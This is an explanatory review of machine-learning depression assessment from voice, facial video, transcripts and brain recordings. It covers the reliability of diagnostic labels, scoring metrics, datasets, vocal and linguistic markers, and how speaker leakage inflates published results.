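# Speech, facial video, transcripts and brain recordings in automated depression assessment: what each signal shows and how reliable their combination is

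## What does an automated depression assessment predict, and how is it scored?

Automated depression assessment uses machine learning to judge, from recordings of a person, whether that person has clinical depression or how severe it is. Usually the person answers questions, describes a picture, or names as many animals as possible in a fixed time while a microphone, and often a camera, records them. Software converts the sound, words and facial movements into numbers, which a statistical model uses to make the judgement. Some research groups also record brain activity, for example with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Each kind of recording is called a signal, or modality. Researchers want to know which signal is most informative about depression, and whether several signals together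 work better than one.

About 280 million people, or 3.8% of the world's population, had depression in 2019, according to *Psychometric Validation of the German International Depression Questionnaire*. Diagnosis requires a trained clinician, and there is a persistent worldwide shortage of them, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025). A system that needed only a short recording could in principle help, but it has to learn from examples already labelled for depression. Those labels come from interviews or questionnaires, which can be wrong, because no blood test or brain scan can diagnose depression.

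### What counts as depression

Major depressive disorder (MDD) is the formal diagnosis for "clinical depression". *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (Macky Aleagha, Zohari and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) follows DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, in describing MDD as involving distinct episodes of at least two weeks, with clear changes in mood, thinking and bodily functions that cause significant distress. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's manual, has a similar core definition of depressed mood or loss of interest for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks.

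A clinician normally diagnoses depression by interview. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in the symposium collection *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, liken the semi-structured interview to a guided conversation. The clinician asks standard questions, adds others where an answer is unclear, and judges whether a symptom is present. A fully structured interview is scripted so that someone without clinical training can read it aloud word for word, which may make the results more repeatable but less valid.

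Clinicians also rate severity, most often with the Hamilton scale (HAMD, or HRSD). *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression* describes a 17-item version in which the interviewer rates each item from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 52. A high score means severe symptoms but does not by itself establish that the person has MDD.

Self-report is the cheapest way to measure depression. The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) has nine items, one for each DSM-5 criterion, and people rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The maximum score is 27. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* gives the usual thresholds as 5 for mild symptoms, 10 for moderate, 15 for moderately severe and 20 for severe. The PHQ-8 omits the item on thoughts of death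 or self-harm, so its maximum is 24. A score of 10 or more is the common cut-off for probable depression on both questionnaires.

### How reliable are the labels?

A model learns only to reproduce the labels attached to the recordings in its training set. A model trained on PHQ-8 scores predicts how people fill in the PHQ-8, while one trained on psychiatrists' diagnoses predicts what those psychiatrists would conclude, including their mistakes. A score for how well a model matches its labels therefore means little without knowing how well two sets of labels for the same people would match each other.

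For clinicians, the usual measure of this is kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. If two clinicians agree on a proportion P_o of patients, and chance alone would make them agree on a proportion P_e, then

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The best-known figure for clinicians' agreement on MDD diagnoses is low. In the DSM-5 field trials, patients at academic centres in the United States and Canada each saw two clinicians on separate occasions. The clinicians interviewed as they usually would, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports a pooled kappa of 0.28 for MDD in adults (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). Across the four sites that measured it, kappa ranged from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 at UCLA. In the same trials, kappa for post-traumatic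 stress disorder (PTSD) was 0.67.

At the Houston site, kappa for MDD was 0.25, and about 36% of the clinic's patients met the diagnosis. On those figures, two clinicians would agree on whether a patient had MDD about 65% of the time, compared with 54% by chance. If the first clinician diagnosed MDD, the second would agree only about 52% of the time.

The criteria for MDD had not changed since the previous edition of the DSM, so their wording cannot explain any drop in reliability. The trial methods, however, had changed. Earlier trials used carefully selected patients and highly trained interviewers, while the DSM-5 trials took patients as they came, most of them with more than one disorder. The field-trial paper describes how that lowers agreement. One clinician might find that a patient meets the full criteria for PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalized anxiety disorder,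 while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms, so they agree only on PTSD. The editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* still called the reliability of MDD "obviously a problem".

Agreement is much higher when raters judge the same recorded interview or repeat a computer-assisted one. In the study of absolutist word usage, an experienced second rater watched videos of a tenth of the diagnostic interviews and reached a kappa of 0.84 with the original interviewers. This is an easier test than repeating the interview, because the patient's answers stay the same. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* did repeat the interview and found a kappa of 0.77 for MDD at any point in life, with 54 of 60 people getting the same result twice. Because the sample was small, the confidence interval is wide, from 0.60 to 0.95.

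In a more recent study without interviews, *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries and asked for a diagnosis. Over all nine cases, agreement on a scale comparable to kappa was 0.48, and years of experience made no significant difference. The doctors did better on the one depression case, with 88% of those who read it naming a depressive disorder, but some may have known the case because it came from a published casebook. Boberg and colleagues also point out that standards have loosened. In the 1970s Spitzer and Fleiss counted only kappas above 0.7 as satisfactory, whereas in the DSM-5 trials anything from 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good".

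A kappa of 0.28 probably overstates the noise in the datasets that depression models learn from, because those datasets tend to compare people who have a firm diagnosis with healthy volunteers. *Unveiling the Landscape of Clinical Depression Assessment* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2025), for example, introduced C-MIND, a Chinese hospital dataset in which two senior psychiatrists examined each participant together and the comparison group was healthy. Telling those groups apart is far easier than what the field-trial clinicians had to do. But the datasets therefore contain few of the uncertain cases that clinicians disagree about, which are common in clinics.

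Questionnaire labels contain errors themselves. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* summarises a meta-analysis by Negeri and colleagues that compared the PHQ-9 with diagnostic interviews. At a cut-off of 10, and with semi-structured interviews as the standard, the PHQ-9 identified 85% of people with major depression and correctly ruled it out in 85% of those without it. A model could therefore reproduce the PHQ-9 labels perfectly and still miss about 15 of every 100 people whom a clinician would diagnose, while flagging about 15 of every 100 whom the clinician would not.

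The size of that gap depends on the type of interview. The sleep-clinic study that gives the PHQ-9 severity bands cites evidence that the questionnaire catches 88% of the cases identified by semi-structured interviews, but only 67% to 75% of those identified by fully structured ones. The proportion of people without depression that it correctly rules out is nearly the same for both.

The cut-off of 10 is also not a natural boundary. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants and found that the cut-off that worked best in each study ranged from 3 to 18, with a median of 10. Much of that spread is presumably noise, because half the studies had 28 or fewer people with major depression. But the scores of people with and without major depression also overlap. Those with major depression averaged 13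 points, and a quarter of them scored 9 or less. In a dataset with a cut-off of 10, that quarter are labelled "not depressed", and a one-point difference on one item can change a person's label by moving their score from 9 to 10.

### From recording to decision

For example, in a system that works from the voice alone, a participant speaks for 45 seconds into a studio microphone that takes 44,100 samples a second. This produces nearly two million numbers, far too many to learn from when the training set holds about a hundred people.

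The next step, feature extraction, therefore condenses the recording. A standard set of acoustic features called eGeMAPS reduces audio to 88 numbers that summarise properties such as pitch, loudness and pauses. Chen and colleagues use that set for audio. For video, they use software that tracks facial muscle movements, gaze and head position and produces 4,963 numbers. For fNIRS, they compute 630 statistics from 45 measuring channels. A newer method feeds the recording into a large pretrained model and takes the numbers from its last internal layer. In their setup, this gives 4,096 numbers for audio or text and 8,192 for video. These numbers, called foundation-model features, may capture more than the hand-designed sets do, but nobody can say what any single one of them represents.

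A classifier then learns which patterns of features go with which label. It may be a random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are combined), a support vector machine (which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the groups) or a neural network. With thousands of features and a hundred people, some patterns will separate the training participants by chance. Learning these chance patterns is called overfitting, and it is more likely with small depression datasets.

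For each new person, the classifier produces a score, say between 0 and 1. The system flags the person as depressed if the score reaches a threshold set by the developer, often 0.5. Lowering the threshold identifies more depressed people but also flags more people who aren't depressed. In a system with several signals, the developer can combine the features, the classifier's internal representations or the final scores, and any such combination is called fusion. Some systems instead predict the questionnaire score itself. Researchers then commonly report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance in points between the predicted score and the real one.

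Researchers test a model on people whose recordings were not used to train it. Chen and colleagues put 60% of their participants into a training set, 20% into a validation set for tuning and 20% into a test set for the final score. All of a person's recordings have to go into the same set, because a model that is trained and tested on the same person can do well by recognising the speaker. A test that keeps speakers separate in this way is called speaker-independent.

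A published score also depends on which held-back set it comes from. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on what participants said in E-DAIC, a set of English interviews. The model had a macro-F1 score of 0.67 on the development set, which they had used to choose its best version, and 0.40 on the test set.

### What the scores mean

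A fifth of C-MIND's 169 participants is about 34 people, so suppose that a test set holds 17 patients with MDD and 17 healthy controls, and that a system gives these results:

| | Flagged as depressed | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 17 patients | 14 | 3 |
| 17 controls | 5 | 12 |

Sensitivity is the share of depressed people whom the system flags, here 14 of 17, or 0.82. Specificity is the share of non-depressed people whom it clears, 12 of 17, or 0.71. Precision is the share of flagged people who are depressed, 14 of 19, or 0.74. Precision depends heavily on how common depression is among the people tested. Here half of them are depressed, a higher share than any general practice would see.

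The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, a kind of average that stays low if either of the two is low. A shortcut is to double the correct decisions for a group and divide by that same number plus all the errors. For the patients:

F1 = (2 × 14) / (2 × 14 + 5 + 3) = 28/36 = 0.78

and for the controls, with "cleared" now the correct decision:

F1 = (2 × 12) / (2 × 12 + 3 + 5) = 24/32 = 0.75

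Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.76. Tossing a coin would give about 0.5 on a balanced test set like this one.

Accuracy in this example is almost the same as macro-F1, at 26 correct out of 34. The two measures can differ widely when one group is much larger. E-DAIC has 66 depressed participants and 209 others, so a system that labelled everyone as not depressed would be right 76% of the time, about as often as the system in the example. But its F1 for the depressed group would be zero, and its macro-F1 only 0.43. This is why macro-F1 has become a common headline figure, and why accuracy on an unbalanced dataset is not very informative on its own.

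All of these numbers depend on the chosen threshold, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person scores higher than a randomly chosen non-depressed one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. The example has 17 × 17 = 289 patient-control pairs; if the patient scored higher in 231 of them, the AUC would be 0.80. A good AUC does not guarantee good decisions. If a different microphone raised everyone's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but the fixed threshold would flag far too many people.

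All of these figures are also imprecise because the test set has only 34 people. If the system had flagged one more of the 17 patients, macro-F1 would have risen from 0.76 to 0.79. The sensitivity of 0.82 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.94. Papers in this field often rank methods by differences of two or three points, which a change in one person's result can produce in a test set of this size.

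### The main datasets

Much of the research uses a handful of datasets. The sizes below come from Watawana and colleagues (DAIC-WOZ and ANDROIDS), Mandal and colleagues (E-DAIC), and Chen and colleagues (MODMA, CMDC and C-MIND). Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

| Dataset | Language | People (depressed / not) | Signals | Task | Label |
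|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English | 189 | Audio, video, transcript | Interview | PHQ-8 |
| E-DAIC | English | 275 (66 / 209) | Audio, video, transcript | Interview | PHQ-8 |
| MODMA | Chinese | 53 (24 / 29) | Audio, EEG | Interview, reading, picture description | Clinical diagnosis; also PHQ-9 |
| CMDC | Chinese | 78 (26 / 52) | Audio, video, transcript | Interview | Clinical diagnosis; also HAMD, PHQ-9 |
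| ANDROIDS | Italian | 116 (64 / 52) | Audio | Interview, reading | Clinical diagnosis |
| C-MIND | Chinese | 169 (86 / 83) | Audio, video, transcript, fNIRS | Interview, picture description, verbal fluency | Clinical diagnosis |
| D-Vlog | English | Video bloggers | Audio, video | Social-media video blogs | No clinical diagnosis |

Four of the seven datasets (MODMA, CMDC, ANDROIDS and C-MIND) use a clinician's diagnosis to label depression. Together they include about 200 people with depression. DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, the most used English datasets, use the PHQ-8. In both, an animated interviewer called Ellie asks the questions. A hidden human operator controlled her in DAIC-WOZ, and she was fully automatic in E-DAIC. D-Vlog was collected from social media. Chen and colleagues left social-media collections out of their comparison of datasets, and Mandal and colleagues warn that such material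 generally lacks clinical validation and that the people in it may not resemble people with a diagnosis.

Papers report different participant counts for the same dataset. Chen and colleagues list 142 people for DAIC-WOZ, 42 of them depressed, while Watawana and colleagues list 189. The smaller number matches the training and development portions without the 47 test interviews. For MODMA, Mandal and colleagues count 23 patients rather than 24. A more serious problem is that Watawana and colleagues found several people in E-DAIC whose depressed or not-depressed label contradicted their own questionnaire score, and had to correct the labels before starting. Two papers that report results on E-DAIC may therefore have scored their models against slightly different labels.

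Scores from different datasets are even harder to compare. All the Chinese datasets in the table have a clinical diagnosis, but none of the English ones do. If a method does better on C-MIND than on DAIC-WOZ, the two scores alone don't show whether the cause is the language, the hospital setting, the tasks, the share of depressed participants or the label. Labels vary even more outside the table. Mandal and colleagues count eight severity scales in depression datasets, some filled in by clinicians and others by patients.

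## What does the sound of the voice carry?

Listeners tend to hear the speech of depressed people as slow, flat and monotonous. Voice-only systems try to detect those qualities in a recording without using a transcript. This approach is practical because any phone can record a voice, the person can talk about anything, and nobody has to store what they said.

### How depression could change speech

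Talking requires a person to find words while coordinating the breath, vocal folds, tongue and lips. Depression can slow both thought and movement, a symptom psychiatrists call psychomotor retardation. Slower thinking would lengthen the pauses between phrases and the delay before an answer, while slower movement would reduce the speaking rate and make vowels less distinct. Rumination, the habit of going over the same negative thoughts, may add to the delays by taking up attention.

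Low arousal would make the voice quieter and its pitch lower or less varied, because someone with little energy pushes less air through the larynx and tenses its muscles less. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and poorer muscle coordination could also make that vibration irregular. Jitter measures how much the vibrations differ in length from one to the next, and shimmer measures how much they differ in strength. Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression across two independent psychiatric cohorts* that high jitter makes a voice sound shaky and high shimmer makes it crackly or hoarse.

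These changes aren't specific to depression. *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* (Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues, 2026) describes similar changes in Parkinson's disease, including incomplete closure of the vocal folds, and suggests slowed movement as the common cause. The microphone, the language and the speaker's age and sex also affect these measurements.

### Which changes replicate?

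Slowed speech is the best-supported vocal sign of depression. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviews 68 studies, 56 of them about depression. Of the 68, 27 measured pauses and 19 measured speech rate. Depressed people generally paused longer or more often and spoke more slowly. But the median study had only 104 participants, and only two of the 68 checked their results on an independent dataset.

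Menne and colleagues asked 135 people at two German clinics, 64 of them with MDD, to talk for a minute about a good event in their lives and a minute about a bad one. Pause length and the length of unbroken stretches of speech were associated with both diagnosis and severity across the two clinics. The link between depression and slower speech also seems to hold across languages, at least within Europe. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more severe depression was associated with slower speech in English, Spanish and Dutch.

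Evidence from the same people at different times is even more persuasive, because their age, sex and accent stay the same. *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity in Patients With Depressive Disorder Undergoing Sleep Deprivation Therapy* describes a pilot study that recorded patients repeatedly during treatment. When they felt better, they spoke faster and paused for less time.

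Few effect sizes are available, and those are moderate. *The Association between Depression Severity, Prosody, and Voice Acoustic Features in Women with Depression* (Seifpanahi et al., 2023) reports that patients took an average of 3.35 seconds to respond to an interviewer. This delay correlated with clinician-rated severity at 0.47, accounting for about a fifth of the variation. With only 30 patients, the correlation was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). Speaking speed did not correlate significantly with severity.

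The evidence on pitch is much weaker. Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues pooled six studies and found that depressed people's average pitch was 1.82 Hz lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). It is also tiny compared with the difference between the sexes. In one of those studies, the healthy women's voices averaged about 84 Hz higher than the men's. But the pooled figure isn't good evidence against an effect either, because one of the six studies compared healthy volunteers with people who had rheumatoid arthritis, not depression, and the review lists another as having no control group.

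The evidence for a narrower pitch range, perhaps the most familiar description of depressed speech, is no better. Five studies in the same review compare pitch variability between two groups. Variability was lower in the depressed group in two studies and higher in one, while in the other two the direction differed between men and women. In the sleep-deprivation study, patients' pitch varied less when they felt better, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

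Jitter and shimmer appear to be the least reliable voice measures. When Menne and colleagues' participants described a bad event, patients had higher values than controls in Aachen but lower values in Oldenburg. One clinic recorded on an iPad and the other on a Samsung tablet, and neither fixed the distance from mouth to microphone. Menne and colleagues conclude that these measures reflect recording conditions more than illness. This matters for prediction too, since a classifier's AUC fell from 0.93 within Aachen to 0.63 when it was tested in Oldenburg.

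### Two ways of turning sound into numbers

The standard eGeMAPS set (extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set) is based on measurements that phoneticians already understood. Software slides a window of a few hundredths of a second along the recording and, at each step, measures properties such as jitter, shimmer and the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. It then summarises each property over the whole recording, for example by its average and spread.

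A clinician can interpret most of the 88 eGeMAPS features. The exceptions include the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the broad shape of the sound spectrum and so the timbre of a voice. Menne and colleagues found that some MFCCs were consistent across their two clinics, but Uy and colleagues found no consistent direction of effect across the 37 studies that used them. A bigger drawback of eGeMAPS for depression is that only six features describe timing, which has the strongest evidence. Averaging over the recording also discards the order of events, so a long silence after a painful question counts the same as one anywhere else.

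Learned representations come from neural networks already trained by other researchers on huge collections of speech. Meta's wav2vec 2.0 is trained on unlabelled recordings with short stretches hidden, and learns to pick the correct sound unit for each gap from several options. Microsoft's WavLM also learns by filling gaps, but some of its training recordings have noise or a second voice mixed in, and the network must still predict the main speaker's sounds. This makes WavLM useful for telling speakers apart as well as recognising words.

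To assess depression with such a network, researchers feed in a recording, take the list of numbers the network produces for each fraction of a second, and average these lists over time. They can leave the network unchanged ("frozen") and train only a small classifier on its output, or continue training part of the network on depression data ("fine-tuning"). Either way, the numbers contain much information unrelated to depression, including the words, the accent, the speaker's identity and the room.

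The choice of network makes some difference to performance. In *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026) fine-tuned four networks on the same depression data. Two versions of Whisper, a speech-recognition network, reached AUCs of 0.687 and 0.668, while two networks designed to verify a speaker's identity reached 0.640 and 0.630. Whisper had been trained on 680,000 hours of speech and the other two on about 4,000, so the amount of training data may explain the gap better than the type of training task.

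### Voice-only tests on thousands of people

The largest peer-reviewed test of a commercial voice tool was reported in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025, *Annals of Family Medicine*). It tested software from Kintsugi, a Californian company that employed three of the five authors. The researchers recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media. Each person filled in the PHQ-9 and answered the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds on their own device.

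The final sample had 14,898 people, with 10,442 used for training and 4,456 for validation. Sensitivity for detecting a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more was 71.3% (95% confidence interval 69.0 to 73.5), and specificity was 73.5% (71.5 to 75.5).

Those figures leave out the 920 people, a fifth of the validation set, who were hardest for the tool to classify. It recommended further evaluation for them instead of giving a verdict. Mazur and colleagues had already excluded 6,574 people, nearly a third of those otherwise eligible, because their audio files were invalid. They describe no third set of people held back for a final test, so they may have chosen the thresholds on the same people they used to evaluate the tool.

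The results also differed by sex. Sensitivity was 74.0% for women and 59.3% for men, while specificity was 68.9% for women and 83.9% for men. The tool therefore flagged women more often, whether or not they scored as depressed. Mazur and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to treat a masculine voice as a sign of not being depressed, because depression is less common in men. This would be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset without reflecting depression.

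More than 45% of the sample scored at or above the cut-off of 10. Mazur and colleagues quote a US rate of major depressive episodes of 8.6%. If only 8.6% of people scored 10 or more, about one in five of those flagged would have a score that high.

Abramenko and colleagues, who were Kintsugi's machine-learning team, describe a successor model trained on 23,743 people and tested on 5,353 others, who talked about neutral subjects such as a favourite holiday. Sensitivity and specificity were both 71.1% at the threshold where they are equal, averaged over PHQ-9 cut-offs of 10 and 15, and the AUC was 0.788. The score is similar to the earlier tool's, but it represents somewhat better performance because the new model gave everybody a result and the earlier one did not.

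It is less clear that the score comes from the voice. The model receives only audio, but Abramenko and colleagues trained part of it to imitate a language model that was given the transcripts. To find out how much the words contributed, they used speech-synthesis software to clone the voice in each of 590 test recordings and generate speech from the same passage of *Frankenstein*. The AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and to 0.67 with a passage from *1984*.

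So much of the model's performance depended on what people said or how they said it, although performance may also have dropped because the model had not encountered synthetic speech before. The model still predicted PHQ-9 scores from the cloned voices better than chance. But a cloned voice also preserves the speaker's sex and approximate age, both of which are related to depression, so the remaining signal may not be a sign of illness.

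Another result from Abramenko and colleagues suggests that the model measures something broader than depression. Its depression and anxiety scores correlate at 0.999, while the questionnaires for the two conditions correlate at 0.846. In practice, the model's two scores measure the same thing, perhaps general distress. They call the reason an open question.

Both evaluations used a questionnaire as the label. Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website, describes a further study against the SCID-5, a diagnostic interview conducted by a clinician. The slides mention an indeterminate rate of 35% but no measured sensitivity or specificity. Kintsugi has since closed and released its models openly.

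Smaller studies usually report better results. *A multimodal feature fusion model integrating voice acoustic features and early key risk factors for early screening of postpartum depression* cites a meta-analysis of 105 speech studies with an average sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 83%. These averages are inflated because they use the highest result from each study. Small studies also often test only whether diagnosed patients can be told apart from healthy volunteers, which is an easier task. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages of Brazilian Portuguese Speakers*, which used patients and healthy controls, reports accuracy of up to 91.67% for women and 80% for men. It included 160 people, only some of whom were in the test group.

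### Does the voice agree with brain activity?

If a voice model has found something real about depression, its output might also track differences in the brain. Tao and colleagues tested this with MODMA, the Chinese dataset of speech and EEG. They took a model design that had worked on Italian and retrained it from scratch on Mandarin speech from 52 people, combining a read passage with answers to interview questions. In speaker-independent tests, the average F1 score over 50 runs was between 82% and 85%, depending on the emotional tone of the questions, and the best run reached 89.6%.

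This shows that the same design can work in two very different languages, but not that depression sounds the same in both, since the Mandarin model was trained on Mandarin speakers.

For the brain comparison, Tao and colleagues had usable EEG from 33 people (13 with MDD and 20 without) who had looked at pictures of emotional faces. They focused on alpha waves, a rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second related to attention. People the voice model rated more likely to be depressed had weaker alpha activity in the first fifth of a second after a fearful face appeared. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to −0.49 across the front and back of the head.

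Tao and colleagues call this a neurophysiological validation, but their design can't support such a strong claim. They pooled patients and controls and looked at brain measures on which the two groups already differed. Any model that separates the groups reasonably well will produce scores that correlate with those measures. The group difference they report at the front of the head implies that diagnosis alone would have an absolute correlation of about 0.45 with alpha activity there, and the voice model's absolute correlations were between 0.37 and 0.48. The voice scores therefore added little information about the brain beyond the diagnosis.

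A better test would look for the link among patients only. Tao and colleagues report a few such correlations, as high as 0.74, between alpha or theta waves and how much a patient's voice score changed with the emotional tone of the question. But these correlations come from 13 people, and the researchers searched dozens of combinations of faces, brain regions, rhythms and time windows, which would turn up a few strong correlations by chance.

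### Is the model recognising depression or the speaker?

Some voice models score far above the 71% found in the large evaluations. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite accuracies of 93.9% and 96.5% on benchmark interviews such as DAIC-WOZ. They suspected that speaker leakage, in which recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test data, was inflating results in the field, and designed an experiment to measure its effect.

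They began with all 189 people in DAIC-WOZ, removed the interviewer's speech and joined every five consecutive utterances into a segment, which gave 6,545 segments. They then set aside 38 people at random and split each person's segments in half. One half, 714 segments in total, became the test set for every experiment.

The two training sets each had 5,117 segments. The first came entirely from the other 151 people, so it included none of the test speakers. For the second, Yeh and colleagues replaced 714 of those segments with the half of the 38 test speakers' segments that was not used for testing. No segment appeared in both training and test data. The two training sets differed only in whether they included speech from the test speakers.

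A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model classified 97.65% of the test segments correctly when its training data included the same speakers, and 58.74% when it did not. The table gives the results for several of the study's models. "Speaker identified" is the share of segments that the model matched to the right person out of 38 when the training set included their speech. Guessing would match 2.6%.

| Model | Accuracy, new speakers | Accuracy, familiar speakers | Speaker identified |
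|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 54.06% | 76.75% | 95.94% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 62.36% | 94.78% | 67.25% |
| wav2vec 2.0 using all layers, fine-tuned | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 66.57% | 96.49% | 88.66% |
| XLS-R (multilingual wav2vec) plus eGeMAPS, fine-tuned | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |

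Even 58.74% flatters the model. One of the other versions scored exactly 54.76% in both conditions, which is 391 of the 714 segments and matches what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. The fine-tuned model beat that by only four points on new speakers. (The macro-F1 column in the paper is less useful here: it gives that version 0.71, but a constant answer would have a true macro-F1 of about 0.35.)

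Each person in DAIC-WOZ has one interview and one label, so a model that can recognise the person can repeat the label without detecting any sign of depression. The models that identified speakers well also gained most from having those speakers in their training data. They may have recognised more than the voice, because both halves of a person's speech came from the same session, with the same microphone and background noise, and the experiment cannot separate these from the speaker.

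Yeh and colleagues also tried to remove information about the speaker's identity from the models through adversarial training. In this method, a second classifier learns to identify the speaker from the network's internal numbers, while the training procedure adjusts the network to make that harder and the depression task easier. This helped the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model only a little. Its accuracy on new speakers rose from 58.74% to 62.36%, but speaker identification accuracy was still 67.25%. For the version that used all of the network's layers, accuracy on new speakers fell from 70.31% to 66.57%.

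The experiment shows that leakage alone can make a weak model look excellent. It doesn't establish that leakage explains any particular published score, or that the voice carries no information about depression. The best model's 70.31% accuracy on new speakers is well above what it would score by giving everyone the same answer, though the figure is imprecise because it comes from only 38 people, each accounting for nearly three percentage points on average. Abramenko and colleagues also kept their speakers separate and reached an AUC of 0.788 on more than 5,000 people.

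A credible test must therefore at least use different speakers from those in the training data. This prevents a model from recognizing individuals, but not from using traits that many people share, such as the sex difference in the Kintsugi results.

Leakage would matter in treatment as well as in research. Yeh and colleagues compare their familiar-speaker condition to a repeat assessment, where a clinic already has recordings of the patient. A model that had learned to associate a patient's voice with the label "depressed" could keep flagging that person after recovery. Researchers can't test for this with DAIC-WOZ, because each participant was interviewed only once. They would need repeated recordings of the same patients, in which the clearest changes so far are in pauses and speaking rate.

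## What do the words carry?

A transcript contains only the words, without the sound of the voice. Depression can show in those words in two ways. Depressed people may talk differently about any subject, for instance by using more negative words, or they may tell the interviewer that they sleep badly and feel hopeless. Most published scores for transcripts do not separate the two.

### Which words go with depression?

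The best-known marker is frequent use of "I", "me" and "my", which psychologists usually interpret as self-focused attention. *Linguistic features in depression* pooled studies comparing depressed people with healthy controls. The difference between the group averages, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), was 0.44 for first-person singular pronouns, 0.72 for negative emotion words and −0.38 for positive ones. If the counts follow bell curves of equal width, a random depressed person would use more first-person singular pronouns than a random control 62% of the time, and more negative emotion words 69% of the time. These percentages correspond to AUCs of 0.62 and 0.69, well below the 0.788 of the large Kintsugi voice model.

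The same markers are even weaker indicators of how severe someone's depression is. In that meta-analysis, severity correlated at 0.19 with pronouns, 0.12 with negative words and −0.21 with positive words. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, which covered 3,758 people and included many unpublished results, reports a correlation of 0.13. At that correlation, pronouns would account for less than 2% of the variation in depression scores.

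Frequent use of "I" is also not specific to depression. *Depression, negative emotionality and self-referential language* found a correlation of 0.10 between the two, which shrank substantially after controlling for negative emotionality, a general tendency to feel bad. Controlling for depression did not similarly weaken the link between "I" and negative emotionality. "I" therefore looks more like a sign of general distress. The Kintsugi model was similarly unspecific, as its depression and anxiety scores were nearly identical.

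Pronoun counts also depend on the language. In *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis*, first-person singular pronouns made up 7.5% of English speakers' words but 3.8% of Italians' and 3.5% of Russians'. Korean speakers often leave out "I", which may be one reason *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link between pronouns and severity in Korean patients.

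The topic matters too. In *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026) randomly assigned 457 students to write for three minutes about either their saddest or their happiest experience. Among those writing about a sad event, students with more depressive symptoms used "I" more (r = 0.15) and had a more negative tone (r = 0.17). Among those writing about a happy event, neither correlation differed reliably from zero. A system that asks about a favourite holiday may therefore not elicit these markers.

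Absolutist words, such as "always", "never" and "completely", are a newer candidate marker of depression. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone proposed them in *In an Absolute State*, after finding more of them in online depression forums than in control forums. *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression* looked for them in the speech of 144 Germans, who recorded themselves three times a day for two weeks. Absolutist words made up 2.12% of the words spoken by people with MDD and 1.60% of those spoken by people who had never been depressed, a difference of about one word in 200. The rate among people with mild symptoms that fell short of a diagnosis was 2.03%, which did not differ significantly from that of either group.

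In that study, the tone of people's answers separated the groups better than absolutist words did. Software labelled an average of 19.7 recordings per person as negative in the MDD group and 5.3 in the never-depressed group. Measured in standard deviations, that gap is more than three times as large as the one for absolutist words. This is hardly surprising, because the recordings began with the question "How are you feeling at the moment?" and depressed people can be expected to say they feel bad.

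Another proposed marker is vagueness about one's own past. In the usual test, a psychologist gives a cue word such as "happy" and asks for a memory of a single event that lasted no more than a day. *The Importance of Memory Specificity and Memory Coherence for the Self* contrasts an overgeneral answer, "Whenever I'm on vacation", with a specific one about going to the movies last Saturday night. Depressed people give more overgeneral answers, and *Nightmare distress mediated the correlation between autobiographical memory specificity and depression* describes their memories as vaguer and less detailed.

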